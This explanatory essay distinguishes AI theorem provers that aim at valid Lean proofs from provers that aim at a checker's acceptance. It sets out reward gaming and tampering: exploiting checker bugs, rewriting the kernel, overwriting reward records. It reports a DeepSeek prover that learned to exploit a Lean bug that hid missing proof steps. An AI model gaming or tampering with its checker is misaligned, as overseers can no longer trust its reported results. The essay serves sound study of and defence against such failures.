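# Optimizing for a formal property and optimizing for a checker's verdict

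## Proofs, proof checkers and reward

Automated theorem provers are programs that search for mathematical proofs, and many current ones are AI systems that learned by practice. In a typical round of practice, a language model receives a theorem written in the language of Lean, a program that checks proofs, and writes a proof. The training software records a 1 if Lean accepts the proof and a 0 if it does not, then adjusts the model to make attempts like those that earned a 1 more likely. Kim and Yun (2026) trained provers this way, with some refinements to the scoring, in *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean*.

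The people who set up such training want valid proofs, but their software measures whether a checker accepts them. A proof's validity depends only on its text and a set of rules, so a proof can be valid even if no computer has checked it. Acceptance is an event in which a particular machine runs a particular program and outputs a particular result. As long as the program has no relevant errors and nobody interferes with it, whatever it accepts is valid. But an invalid text could be accepted if it exploited a mistake in the program, or if a system with access to the machine altered the program or overwrote the file that holds the result. A system that aims at valid proofs has no use for these methods, but one that aims at accepted proofs might. The two may behave exactly alike as long as the checker works and neither system can tamper with it.

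### Formal statements and formal proofs

Mathematicians mostly write proofs in prose, and other mathematicians judge whether the argument holds. A formal language takes the judgment out. Its grammar fixes which strings of symbols count as sentences, and a list of axioms and rules of inference fixes which sentences one may write down at which point. A formal statement is a claim in such a language, so the rules already settle what would count as a proof of it. A formal proof is a finite list of sentences in which every line is an axiom, an assumption, or the result of applying a rule to earlier lines. Here is one with three lines, where P and Q stand for any two sentences:

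1. P (assumption)
2. If P, then Q (assumption)
3. Q (from lines 1 and 2, by modus ponens)

Modus ponens is the rule that allows the line "B" once a proof contains the lines "A" and "If A, then B". A program checks line 3 by comparing symbols. It confirms that line 2 has the form "If A, then B", that the A part matches line 1, and that the B part matches line 3. The check doesn't depend on what P and Q mean. If line 3 were "R", the comparison would fail. Longer proofs need more comparisons, and richer logics need more elaborate ones, but checking them is still mechanical.

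A prover has no comparable guide to which lines to write. With ten sensible options at each step, a twenty-step proof is one of 10²⁰ possible sequences, and in practice the options are open-ended. For formal languages rich enough to express ordinary arithmetic, no program can decide, for every statement, whether a proof exists. A search that has failed for a year may therefore be a day from finding a proof, or there may be no proof to find.

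The Riemann hypothesis shows how much longer it can take to find a proof than to check one. The hypothesis is a claim about where a certain function equals zero, with consequences for how the prime numbers are distributed, and it stood open from 1859 until November 2026. The mathematician Levent Alpöge then released an AI-written proof that runs to 17 million lines of Lean, according to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reported that one checker went through the complete proof, a file of about 62 gigabytes, in 28 minutes on 80 processor threads, and that another took just over three minutes on 64.

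A checker works on the formal statement it receives, which may differ from what its author meant. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post on how to read claims of computer-checked proof, gives an example. Someone could write Fermat's Last Theorem as the claim that aⁿ + bⁿ does not equal cⁿ for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n at least 3. Lean compiles this statement without an error, but the statement is false because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. The opposite mistake, which makes a hard theorem easy, would be worse, because the checker might then accept a valid proof of the wrong statement.

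Of the about 290 results that OpenAI released with Lean code in October 2026, around 38 came with code that doesn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had not claimed that this code did.

### Inside a proof assistant

Few people would want to write out every step of a serious formal proof. A proof assistant is software that lets the user write something shorter and fills in the rest. The Lean Language Reference's *Elaboration and Compilation* divides Lean's work into stages. A parser turns the characters of a file into a syntax tree, and macro expansion replaces convenient notation with more basic notation. The elaborator then translates the result into Lean's much simpler core language and supplies whatever the user left implicit. These stages make up the front end, and their output goes to the kernel, a small program that checks it against the rules of the core language.

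Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*, illustrate the core language with the theorem that "P and Q" implies "Q and P". In Lean, a proof of "P and Q" is a pair, consisting of a proof of P and a proof of Q. The complete proof of the theorem is then a function that takes such a pair and returns it in the opposite order:

`fun P Q ⟨hp, hq⟩ ↦ ⟨hq, hp⟩`

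This object is a proof term, and it is what the kernel examines. Users seldom write proof terms by hand. They write tactics, which are small programs that build the term. For this theorem they can write `intro P Q h; simp [h]`, which names the hypothesis h and then simplifies with it. Tactics can be arbitrarily complicated, and even faulty, because the kernel still has to check the term they build. *Type Checking in Lean 4*, a guide to the kernel, makes this point about proofs that the user exports from Lean and checks separately. Even then, the user has to place some trust in the operating system and the hardware.

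Every proof also rests on axioms, which the kernel takes as given. Lean has three standard ones. Roughly, two statements that imply each other are equal; one can pick a member from any collection known to have one; and when one groups objects by some relation, related objects become equal in the grouping. The Lean community's *Did you prove it?* points out that users can add further axioms, including false ones. An axiom that contradicts the others makes every statement provable, so a careful reader has Lean print the axioms behind a theorem and looks for any beyond the standard three.

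The same list also shows unfinished work. Someone writing a long proof can put the word `sorry` in place of a missing step and carry on, and Lean turns the gap into an axiom named `sorryAx`, which appears in the list. The editor's usual sign of success, a blue double check mark beside the theorem, can appear even when the theorem depends on an earlier result that contains a `sorry`. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* therefore describes stricter checks to use according to how far one trusts the proof's source. It reserves the strictest for proofs that may be malicious, including AI-generated proofs that nobody has reviewed.

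Part of the worry is that a Lean file is a program whose tactics can perform arbitrary actions on the computer that runs them. The strictest procedure builds the proof in an isolated environment, exports the proof term as plain data, and has several independently written kernels check that data outside that environment. The Lean and Mathlib communities likewise checked the Riemann proof from a plain-data export, so malicious code in the source files could not interfere with the check.

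### Reinforcement learning with a checker

In reinforcement learning, an agent chooses actions using a policy, a rule that gives each action available in a situation a probability. A reward function assigns a number, the reward, to what happens. An update then adjusts the policy's numerical parameters so that actions that led to higher reward become more probable. This cycle repeats, often millions of times.

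Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, the system that Hubert and colleagues describe, applies this to Lean. The situation is Lean's display of the current hypotheses and the goals still open. An action is a tactic. The policy is a neural network with 3 billion parameters that proposes tactics, and a search procedure follows up the promising ones. Each tactic brings a reward of −1, and the attempt ends when Lean verifies a complete proof or the computing budget runs out. A proof in five tactics thus totals −5 and a proof in twelve totals −12, which favours short proofs. (Where a proof splits into separate subgoals, only the longest branch counts.)

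This scheme uses Lean's verdict to select training data, without adding a bonus for acceptance. It passes verified proofs and disproofs to the learning algorithm and discards failed attempts. The network learns largely by imitating its own successes, with a small share of human-written proofs mixed in. By 2024, AlphaProof had been trained well enough this way to reach the score of a silver medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad, together with a separate geometry system.

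Its training problems were some 80 million formal statements, which a language model had translated from about a million problems in ordinary language. Many of the translations must have been wrong, since the final version of the translator correctly translated only 60% of a test set of Olympiad problems on a single try. Hubert and colleagues could use the faulty ones anyway, because a mistranslated problem is still a definite formal statement that the system can try to prove or disprove.

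In AlphaProof's environment, a tactic fails if the term it produces contains the placeholder `sorry`. Without that rule, the tactic `sorry` would have closed any goal for a penalty of 1, and training would have favoured it over nearly every real proof. Each finished proof is also checked in a separate run of standard Lean and tested to confirm that it uses only the three standard axioms. Hubert and colleagues call the resulting assurance absolute, on the assumption that the kernel and the axioms are sound.

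Kim and Yun use the verdict directly as a number. For a proof attempt $Y$, the score $g(Y)$ is 1 if Lean accepts and 0 otherwise. The model makes a group of attempts at the same theorem, and the algorithm compares each with the group:

$$A_i = \frac{g(Y_i) - \text{mean}(g)}{\text{std}(g)}$$

If Lean accepts two of eight attempts, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each accepted attempt gets roughly +1.7 and each rejected one roughly −0.6. The update makes the text of the accepted attempts more probable and the text of the rejected ones less probable, with limits that keep any one change small. If all eight fail, no attempt differs from the average and the model learns nothing from the outcome.

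That is one reason to look for finer feedback. Within a failed proof, Kim and Yun give one score to the tactics before the first error and another to the faulty tactic and everything after it. The gains were modest. On MiniF2F, a set of competition problems, one prover's solve rate with 64 attempts per problem rose from 56.7% to 59.2%, and on the harder ProofNet set it stayed at about 19%. The finer scores come from the front end's record of errors, so the reward depends on much more software than the kernel.

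Practical limits also affect which proofs receive a reward of 1. Kim and Yun gave Lean 15 seconds to check each proof in training, so a valid proof that took 20 seconds to check would presumably have received no reward.

### Optimization, instrumental goals and reward tampering

Optimization is the search through a set of options for one that scores highly on some measure. Training optimizes a policy's parameters for reward, and a trained prover may also optimize when it looks for a sequence of tactics that closes a goal. What the trained system aims at, if anything, cannot be inferred from the update rule alone, and researchers disagree about it.

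Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, define instrumental goals for agents that optimize their reward. Such an agent has an instrumental goal to cause an event if it can cause the event and the event increases the reward the agent observes. For a prover, one such goal would be to establish a useful intermediate result. They also distinguish the reward function the designers intend from the implemented one, which is typically a program on a nearby computer. For a prover, the implemented reward function is Lean together with the script that converts Lean's answer into a number.

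Reward tampering is improper influence on the process that produces the reward, either on the implemented reward function or on the information that reaches it. Everitt and colleagues distinguish it from gaming, in which the agent exploits an existing flaw to collect reward without interfering with the process. A prover is gaming if it submits a bogus proof that an untouched kernel accepts because of a bug, and tampering if it rewrites the kernel to accept everything. Their paper uses causal diagrams to work out when tampering would be an instrumental goal.

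By the end of 2026, AI models had become very good at finding bugs in proof checkers, and some people wondered whether a prover might quietly exploit one instead of finding a real proof. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026), a developer close to Lean, wrote that he had yet to see an AI agent try this without explicit instructions. He wrote one of the checkers that accepted the Riemann proof and would be likely to hear of such a case, though his remark can only cover attempts that somebody noticed.

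## The difference between a valid proof and an accepted one

Suppose a prover receives a formal statement T and submits a string of symbols s. A little notation is enough to state exactly how s being valid differs from s being accepted.

Valid(s, T) means that s is a proof of T. For any s and T, the rules of the formal language make this either true or false. C(s, T) = 1 means that the checker's program, treated as the mathematical function its text defines, bugs included, returns "accept" on s and T. V = 1 means that the machine running the checker reports "accept" at a given time. This is a physical event, such as certain characters appearing in a file.

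A system could aim at any of these, or at the reward R that the training software records afterwards. That makes four possible targets:

- The validity target is that Valid(s, T) holds.
- The program target is that C(s, T) = 1.
- The verdict target is that V = 1.
- The reward target is that R be high, however that comes about.

### From an informal claim to a recorded reward

Something different can go wrong at each step between the claim somebody has in mind and R. First, a person or a language model translates the claim into T, and the prover writes s. A machine then runs the checker's program on s, and a script turns the machine's report into R.

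The translation may be wrong, as in the version of Fermat's Last Theorem that lets the numbers be zero. The logician Jon Barwise remarked in *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness* (1989) that people often make errors when they turn an English description into a formal specification. No later step will catch such a mistake, because the checker receives only T.

A programming mistake can make C disagree with Valid. A checker is sound if C(s, T) = 1 only when Valid(s, T) holds. A soundness bug breaks this rule and lets the program accept a proof of something false, which has happened in real proof checkers. A program can also reject a valid proof, which is a nuisance but doesn't lead anyone to believe a false theorem.

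V can differ from C(s, T) if a memory fault, an altered file or a time limit changes what the machine reports. If the software stops every check after 15 seconds, as in Kim and Yun's training, the machine won't accept a valid proof that takes 20 seconds to check, although the program would have accepted it eventually. R can differ from V if the script credits the wrong attempt or a system with access to the record changes the number.

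Alan Turing drew a related distinction in 1950 between errors of functioning and errors of conclusion, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Philosophy of Computer Science* recounts. An error of functioning occurs when the hardware fails to carry out a program's instructions, as with a memory fault during a check. An error of conclusion occurs when the machine carries them out faithfully but still doesn't do what people needed, as when it faultlessly checks a mistranslated theorem. In the same entry, correctness is mathematical when it relates two abstract things and empirical when it relates a program to a physical machine. In the chain, correctness becomes an empirical matter at the step from C to V.

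### What an action can change

Q can be proved from P and "If P, then Q" in three lines. A system could cut the power to the checker, rewrite Lean, or persuade every mathematician to give up modus ponens, and the three lines would still be a proof under the rules that originally defined Valid. As Paulson (2025) puts it in *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer*, a theorem will always be a theorem. If people adopted other rules, those rules would define a different relation.

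The same holds for C. If someone overwrites the checker with another program, the machine computes a different function from then on, but the value of C at s doesn't change. This depends on C referring to one particular program. The aim "the program installed on this machine tomorrow accepts s" belongs with the verdict target, because a system can achieve it by installing a more lenient program tonight.

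V and R depend on the state of the world, and the system's actions can change them. The system may also be able to influence the choice of T by persuading someone to pose an easier problem, but only before T is fixed.

A system can aim at validity even though no action can change whether a given s is a proof of T, because the system chooses which s to submit. Similarly, someone looking for a whole number whose square is 1,369 can't change what 37² equals, but can choose to write down 37 rather than 36.

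One can put this a little more formally. Let a stand for everything the system does, and let out(a) be the string it submits in the course of doing it. The two kinds of target then score a course of action differently:

$$U_{\text{validity}}(a) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \mathrm{Valid}(\mathrm{out}(a), T) \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases} \qquad U_{\text{verdict}}(a) = P(V = 1 \mid a)$$

Two courses of action that submit the same string always get the same validity score, even if one of them also rewrites the checker. Their verdict scores can differ, and if the string isn't a valid proof, the one that rewrites the checker will usually score higher.

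Everitt and colleagues' causal diagrams lead to the same conclusion. In such a diagram, arrows run from causes to effects, and influencing something can be an instrumental goal only if it lies on a path of arrows from the agent's decision to its reward. The checker's memory lies on such a path when the target is the verdict, but not when the target is validity, because then every path goes through the submitted string. The method can only rule instrumental goals out, since a path just means that influence is possible. It also doesn't rule out that a validity-seeking system might want things that would help it find a better string, such as more computers.

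### Gaming and tampering

The four targets make it easier to distinguish gaming from tampering. In the table, "met" means the event brings about what the target requires.

| What happens | Validity | Program | Verdict | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A valid proof passes an ordinary check | met | met | met | met |
| A bogus proof triggers a bug in an untouched kernel | missed | met | met | met |
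| The system rewrites the kernel, which then accepts a bogus proof | missed | missed | met | met |
| The system overwrites the reward record after a rejection | missed | missed | missed | met |
| A time limit stops the check of a valid proof | met | met | missed | missed |

In the third row, the program target refers to the original kernel. The bug in the second row is gaming, while the rewriting and overwriting are tampering. A kernel without bugs would prevent the gaming, but a system that can replace the kernel could still tamper with it. Sealing off the machine would stop the tampering but not fix the bug.

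Everitt and colleagues say an agent tampers with its reward function if it influences the function by breaking a condition that the designers assumed would hold, for example that the agent leaves the function's source code alone. Physical facts alone therefore don't settle whether an agent has tampered, because someone first has to decide which part of the world is the reward function and what the conditions are.

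Some versions of a Super Mario game contain a bug that lets a player run arbitrary code by making a particular sequence of moves, and a capable agent might use it to set its own score. Everitt and colleagues list this as tampering with the reward function, even though the agent would only be playing the game. A proof could do something similar if its text made the checker overwrite part of its own memory. One could call the first such submission gaming, since an unmodified checker received an input and accepted it. But if the damage persists and the checker goes on to accept an ordinary bogus proof that contains no exploit, the first submission has tampered with the checker. Checking a plain-data export prevents attacks through Lean's tactics, though a bug in the program that reads the data could allow a different attack.

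### Three hard cases

A particle from space can flip a bit in a computer's memory. Suppose this happens just as the checker is about to reject a bogus proof, and the machine reports "accept" instead. By luck, the proof meets the verdict target, but it misses the validity and program targets. The prover has neither gamed nor tampered with anything. If it then resubmits the same text a million times in the hope of another flip, it is exploiting the unreliability of the hardware. This is best called gaming, because the prover is using an existing flaw in the device that produces the reward and hasn't interfered with the machine. Gaming usually meets the program target, but it can miss it, as it does here, when the flaw is in the hardware and the program has no bug to exploit.

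Suppose that the developers discover a soundness bug and install a repaired program on Tuesday. A bogus proof that relies on the bug still meets the program target for the old program, because that program is a function and hasn't changed, but it misses the program target for the new one. The machine would have accepted the proof on Monday and will reject it on Wednesday. A program target must therefore be defined for a particular program and a verdict target for a particular time, while the validity target needs neither. If the prover installed the repair without permission, the reports would become more accurate, but it would still be tampering if the designers had assumed that the prover would leave the checker alone.

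If the official definition of "proof" is "whatever this program accepts", then validity and acceptance by the program are the same property, and the program cannot accept an invalid proof.

Whether people really hold such a definition depends on what they do when the program's outputs don't fit it. In *Computational Intention*, Turner (2020) compares two uses of the ordinary definition of the greatest common divisor. A programmer who uses it as a specification will correct the program if the outputs don't fit. Someone who finds an unfamiliar program on a piece of paper may guess that it computes greatest common divisors, and will drop the guess if the outputs don't fit.

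When a kernel turns out to accept a proof of a contradiction, developers repair the kernel rather than conclude that contradictions are provable, so they treat the logic's rules as the standard for the program. If a community instead counted whatever the program accepts as valid, the validity and program targets would merge, and an accepted proof would show only that the program accepts it. The verdict target would still be separate, because a machine can fail to run the program correctly. It would disappear as a separate target only if "this program" meant the physical machine and whatever it reports. Being a proof would then no longer be a logical property, since altering the hardware could make any string a proof.

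### Kripke on what a machine computes

Calling a machine's report a mistake means comparing a physical object with a mathematical function. Saul Kripke argued in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982) that the object's behaviour doesn't determine which function that should be.

The book is mainly about meaning. A sceptic asks what makes it true that a person has always meant addition by "plus", rather than "quaddition", which gives the same results as addition when both numbers are below 57 and gives 5 otherwise. For example, 68 and 57 make 125 by addition but 5 by quaddition. If the person has never dealt with numbers of 57 or above, all their past answers fit both. Even granting perfect memory and full access to the person's mind and behaviour, the sceptic claims that no fact singles out addition.

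Kripke argues that a machine that embodies addition cannot supply the missing fact. Burgess (2016), in *Kripke on Functionalism*, sets out the argument using the transcript of a 1984 lecture. Every real machine has limited storage and eventually breaks down, so its outputs never match the whole of a function such as multiplication. It doesn't help to add that the machine would give the right products if it didn't malfunction, because to malfunction is to fail to do what one is supposed to do, and physics does not specify what a machine is supposed to do. A machine malfunctions only relative to a particular program it is taken to implement. Burgess's example of a rival program is "nultiplication", which agrees with multiplication below an enormous number N and gives zero from N on. If N is larger than any number anyone will ever enter, no actual calculation will distinguish the two.

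The same construction works for proof checkers. Let C* agree with C on every string of fewer than N symbols and accept all longer ones. A machine that runs Lean's kernel fits both functions. The particle that flipped a bit caused an error relative to C, but not relative to a function that accepts exactly that string at exactly that point in the machine's history.

For artefacts, Burgess gives the obvious reply on Kripke's behalf that the machine's designers intended it to carry out one algorithm and not the other. This works well enough for Lean, whose developers have written down what the kernel is for. But it doesn't satisfy the sceptic, who will ask what made C, rather than C*, the algorithm they intended.

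Other replies try to do without designers. Stabler (1987), in *Kripke on functionalism and automata*, argued that the standard account of what it is to compute a function needs only a minor, natural addition to escape the problem without circularity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) discusses several more. Jared Warren appeals to the answers a person is stably disposed to give in normal conditions, when sober and clear-headed. The entry's objection is that a person who meant some deviant function and regularly got it wrong could give the same answers. David Lewis thought addition is a more natural thing to mean, because adding continues in the same way when the numbers get big and quadding doesn't. Paul Boghossian sees no obvious notion of naturalness that covers both physical properties and mathematical functions. Some philosophers take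 facts about meaning to be basic, which Kripke considered a desperate move that leaves those facts mysterious.

The four targets can be defined without settling this dispute. The sceptic accepts addition itself and doubts only which function the word "plus" stands for. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein* explains, the addition function fixes the sum of 68 and 57 whatever anyone means by "plus". The same reasoning applies to Valid and C. If the doubt succeeds, it affects all words equally, including "accept" and "reward", so it gives no reason to think that a verdict target is better defined than a validity target.

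Kripke's argument matters more when the question is which target a trained system has. A record of valid proofs that a working checker accepted fits all four targets. With a calculator, one can appeal to what the designers intended, but people don't write a trained prover's aims into it line by line, and training may not have produced the aims they wanted. The answer has to depend on some other fact about the system, such as what it would do if the checker accepted an invalid proof or rejected a valid one.

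### Fetzer on programs and physical machines

In 1969 the computer scientist Tony Hoare called programming an exact science, in which one can in principle deduce all the consequences of running a program in a given environment from the program's text. The philosopher James Fetzer attacked this idea in *Program Verification* (1988). He argued that people can prove things about an algorithm because it is a logical structure, but that a program is a causal model of such a structure. A program runs on a physical machine, and knowledge of how a physical machine will behave is always uncertain. Fetzer concluded that no generally applicable and completely reliable way to guarantee a program's performance is possible, even in theory. The paper drew angry letters, some of them aimed at the editor who had published it.

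Barwise reviewed the more thoughtful replies to Fetzer. Bevier, Smith and Young argued that when a computer is described down to its logic gates, the difference between a physical gate and the Boolean function it computes becomes too small to matter. They said denying that such a function can describe a gate would mean denying that mathematics can describe anything physical. They presented verification as a physical science that aims at very accurate predictions. Dobson and Randell accused Fetzer of confusing why a program works with why people believe it works. In their view, a correctness proof is evidence, and it shows only that certain kinds of error are impossible.

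None of these critics claimed that a proof could establish how the hardware would behave. Barwise thought that Fetzer had distinguished real computers from mathematical models of them, and that Fetzer's opponents had been less clear about the difference. Theorems about programs are theorems about the model, and they apply to a real computer to the extent that the model fits it. The same is true of all applied mathematics, and models of computers fit unusually well. Reiner Haehnle, a computer scientist, makes a similar distinction by reserving the word "program" for the mathematical object and "code" for what runs.

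Paulson writes that Fetzer's argument would be fatal only to someone who thought verification makes testing unnecessary. The developers of seL4, an operating system kernel with a full proof of its functions, still test it. For instance, they test the code that the proof assumes is correct, and whether the interface is the one they meant to build. Testing has limits too. Paulson writes that a good driver can judge a car after a short trip, but a computer may be like a car that drives beautifully but explodes if exactly 26 leaves blow underneath it.

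Fetzer seems to be right about the step from C to V but too gloomy about its importance for ordinary engineering, where hardware errors aren't deliberate. The step matters more when a prover aims at the verdict. Models of computers fit well under normal conditions, but a prover that alters the machine creates abnormal ones. Proving a kernel's program sound closes the gap between Valid and C, so no string can make that program accept an invalid proof, but it doesn't show that the machine will keep running that program.

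### Relying on a checker and wanting its verdict

One objection to this distinction is that a prover cannot observe Valid(s, T) directly. It can only run a test, either in an external checker or somewhere in its own network, and either test is a physical process that may contain bugs or break down. On this view, a system that supposedly aims at validity is really aiming at a favourable verdict from its own internal test, and it could get one by corrupting that test.

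The premise is true, also of human mathematicians, but the conclusion doesn't follow, because using an instrument to find something out is different from wanting it to give a certain reading. A person who wants a warm room may have no better guide than a thermometer. Holding a match under it to raise the reading would make sense for someone who wanted a high reading, but it would leave the person who wants a warm room knowing less about the room.

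Suppose a prover assigns a draft a 50% chance of being valid, and the checker accepts 99% of valid drafts and 0.1% of invalid ones. If the checker accepts the draft, the chance that it is valid rises to about 99.9%. If the prover first rewrites the checker to accept everything, acceptance is certain, but the chance that the draft is valid stays at 50%. Rewriting the checker therefore achieves the goal of a system optimizing for acceptance, but it deprives a system optimizing for validity of a reliable way to test its proofs.

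Everitt and colleagues reach a similar result for what they call direct learning. Their agent tries to optimize an intended reward function that it can't observe but learns about from data a user provides. Under certain assumptions, the only instrumental goal it can have for the data is to make them more informative. One assumption is that the reward doesn't depend on the data themselves, and a target that depends on a checker's verdict violates it. In their example, an agent in a small grid world goes straight to a user whose corrections it trusts, and it would not update on an untrustworthy source.

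They also point out that an agent that wants information may get it by unpleasant means, such as forcefully interrogating the user, and that its designers have to supply some prior idea of how the data relate to the truth. If that idea doesn't allow for corrupted data, such data may mislead the agent. A prover is better off in this respect than an agent that has to learn what a person wants, because the rules of proof are explicit. If it doubts one check, it can run another with a separately written kernel, or go through the suspicious step symbol by symbol. These are physical processes too, but they are unlikely to share the same fault.

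A system that optimizes for validity may still submit an invalid proof by mistake if its internal test has a bug. A system that optimizes for acceptance would submit the same proof on purpose, and an observer couldn't distinguish the two by the submission alone. The difference would become visible if both systems learned about the bug while the external checker still accepted the proof. The first system would then have a reason to withdraw the proof and keep searching, while the second would have a reason to submit it again.

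## Where proof checkers have accepted invalid proofs, and the repairs

In April 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a theorem prover that had learned from Lean's verdicts. *DeepSeek-Prover-V2* (Ren, Shao and colleagues, 2025) describes its reinforcement learning. In each round the model received 256 theorems and wrote 32 candidate proofs of each, with a reward of 1 for a proof Lean accepted and 0 otherwise. The largest version, with 671 billion parameters, solved 88.9% of the MiniF2F test problems with up to 8,192 attempts at each. A 7-billion-parameter version went through the same kind of training, and some of the "proofs" it learned to write were missing a step.

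### A missing step in the front end

These proofs relied on a flaw in Lean 4.9.0, the version DeepSeek used. Lean has a tactic that searches the library for a lemma that fits the current goal. When it can't close the goal, it should leave a visible `sorry` as a placeholder for the missing step. Vamshi and Yang (2026) explain in *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving* that under certain conditions Lean failed to report the placeholder, and the file compiled as if the step were there.

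The kernel had not accepted anything false. Jason Rute, who works on AI for theorem proving, discussed the case on Lean's forum, in the thread *A more robust RL pipeline?* by GasStationManager (2025). He pointed out that if the front end drops a theorem, the kernel reports no errors because it never receives it. He thought DeepSeek had trusted the front end too much. The checker in this training was all the software between the submitted text and the recorded 1, so the bogus proofs met the program, verdict and reward targets and missed only validity. This was gaming because the model did not change that software.

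One of the bogus proofs was for the theorem that if n non-negative numbers multiply to 1, their sum is at least n. The model tried to derive this from the inequality between arithmetic and geometric means, but used the search tactic where it needed to prove that inequality. Rute noted that nobody in the discussion had seen the model's reasoning, and that the model may have taken the tactic for a legitimate step. The proof is consistent with this, because the inequality is true and a person stuck at the same point might have tried the same tactic. Either way, a reward of 1 reinforces that line of the proof. The episode is good evidence that training on a verdict can reinforce an exploit the model stumbles on, but weak evidence about whether models search for exploits unprompted.

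The flaw was still distorting results in August 2026. Vamshi and Yang ran the small model on the 659 problems of PutnamBench, a set of university competition problems in Lean, in two ways. In plain sampling the model just writes a number of complete proofs. In their tree search, a model in one role breaks the problem into subgoals, in another role it scores them, and in a third it writes proofs, while Lean's acceptances steer the search towards the more successful branches. A proof counted as a success if it compiled and a scan found no `sorry`. Vamshi and Yang then looked up the axioms behind every success and removed those that rested on `sorryAx`:

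| Attempts per problem | Removed from plain sampling | Removed from tree search |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 4 | 11 |
| 128 | 8 | 19 |

Vamshi and Yang decline to attribute the counts to the search procedure, and say they report them only to show that such audits are necessary. Their caution seems right. With a different prover, the same tree search also solved more problems than plain sampling, 26 against 18 at 32 attempts, so we would expect some increase in bogus successes too. The counts are too small to tell whether searching for acceptance also steered the proofs toward the flaw. The model's parameters stayed fixed throughout, so it was not learning the exploit during the search.

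As a different remedy, GasStationManager asked the language models o3 and Claude Opus 4 to read the bogus proof without access to Lean. Both flagged the missing step. But both also rejected another DeepSeek proof because they couldn't follow its dense chain of tactics. Lean accepts that proof, which shows that exactly 11 numbers below 1,000 have exactly three divisors.

### Bugs in the kernel

The Collatz conjecture is that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add one when it is odd. On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an apparent disproof that he had produced with AI assistance. It contained no `sorry`. Lean's kernel accepted it, and so did a week-old version of nanoda, an independent checker that Chris Bailey wrote in Rust.

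Three days later Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of False, a statement from which every other statement follows, so the fault had nothing to do with Collatz. Leonardo de Moura, Lean's chief architect, explains it in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026). Lean lets users define types in terms of themselves, for instance a tree as a node with a list of smaller trees. The kernel builds an auxiliary type for such definitions. During this construction, it dropped any parameter that the original type declared but never used, and it did not type-check whatever was supplied for that parameter. The front end would have caught the problem, but a Lean file can contain programs that pass definitions directly to the kernel.

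This was a soundness bug, a gap between Valid and C, and de Moura's team pushed a fix within an hour of the report.

Nanoda did check the spot that Lean's kernel skipped, but it had an unrelated bug and failed to verify one name in another kind of expression. The disproof placed an expression that exploited this bug in that spot. Jeremy Chen had reported the nanoda bug, and a fix had come out a week before the report of the Lean bug, so a current copy of nanoda would have rejected the file. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the model had seen the nanoda report. Breitner hypothesized that models strong enough to find the Lean bug had just become available.

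Until then kernel bugs had been rare. *Lean4Lean*, a paper on another checker for Lean, notes that nobody reported a soundness bug in the kernel of Lean 3, the previous version, over its whole release history. In 2026 people found several kernel bugs in quick succession. Early in the year people working with Claude found bugs in the kernel of Rocq, another widely used proof assistant. Three days before Kumar's disproof appeared, Lean's developers released a repair for a different soundness bug, which Patrick Hulin had found with GPT-5.6 Sol. The developers play down this bug in the release notes for version 4.32.1 (2026), because exploiting it required a malicious program running in the same process as the kernel, and such a program has more direct ways to get an invalid proof accepted.

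After the Collatz episode, Daniel Selsam of OpenAI helped Lean's developers search the kernel for bugs with an AI specialized in cybersecurity. The search led to six fixes. According to Lean's release notes (2026) for version 4.33.0, three fixed soundness bugs, one fixed a possible soundness bug, and two fixed mistakes not known to threaten soundness. De Moura reports that Nanoda caught all of the mistakes.

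Software underneath the kernel can also fail. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*, published by the security firm Trail of Bits in September 2026, includes a picture of Lean 4.33.1 showing blue check marks beside a nonsensical proof of the theorem. The firm found the bug while using GPT-5.6 to review code. It was in a low-level function that extracts part of a text string, and it affected every stable version of Lean through 4.33.1. Trail of Bits stressed that this was not a soundness issue in the kernel. If C is the kernel as its source code defines it, the gap here was between C and V, because what the computer ran and displayed also depended on other code.

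### A valid proof of the wrong statement

Kevin Buzzard, the mathematician behind Xena, proposed four questions in November 2026 to ask on hearing that Lean has checked a proof. Does the Lean statement match the informal one? Does the code compile? Does it prove the theorem as stated? Does it exploit a bug in the official kernel?

About 38 of the OpenAI results fail the first question because their Lean code leaves out the main theorem. The main theorem of one of these papers is Lech's multiplicity conjecture, which had been open in algebra since 1960. The paper's Lean code proves Corollary 5.4, which Buzzard calls an impressive achievement but not the headline result. Lean correctly accepted the proof of the corollary, but the conjecture has no formal proof, so it would be a mistake to read "checked in Lean" as covering it.

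A Lean expert can usually tell what a statement means by reading it, but there can be a lot to read. When Buzzard wrote, a Lean version of the Hodge conjecture depended on more than 10,000 lines of definitions on top of Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library, whose contents human experts check. The company Axiom had announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which gives a complete list of the basic building blocks of finite groups. The definitions needed for its statement are in about 5,600 lines of AI-generated code, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all the trickiest ones.

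He thought the proof by Axiom's system was the best evidence that the statement was right. This makes some sense. If a definition described the wrong group, the right one would probably be missing from the list, so the theorem would be false and a sound checker would not accept a proof of it. But the argument doesn't work for a definition that is too broad, since that would make the theorem easier to prove.

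A small exercise suggests that mistakes of this kind are more common than kernel bugs. Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* applied Buzzard's questions to 26 Lean files that support pages on a website written by AI models. Six kernels accepted all 26 files. Two files no longer compiled under the current version of Lean, and thirteen statements on the website were stronger than what the files proved. AI agents did the reading, so the exact count is somewhat uncertain.

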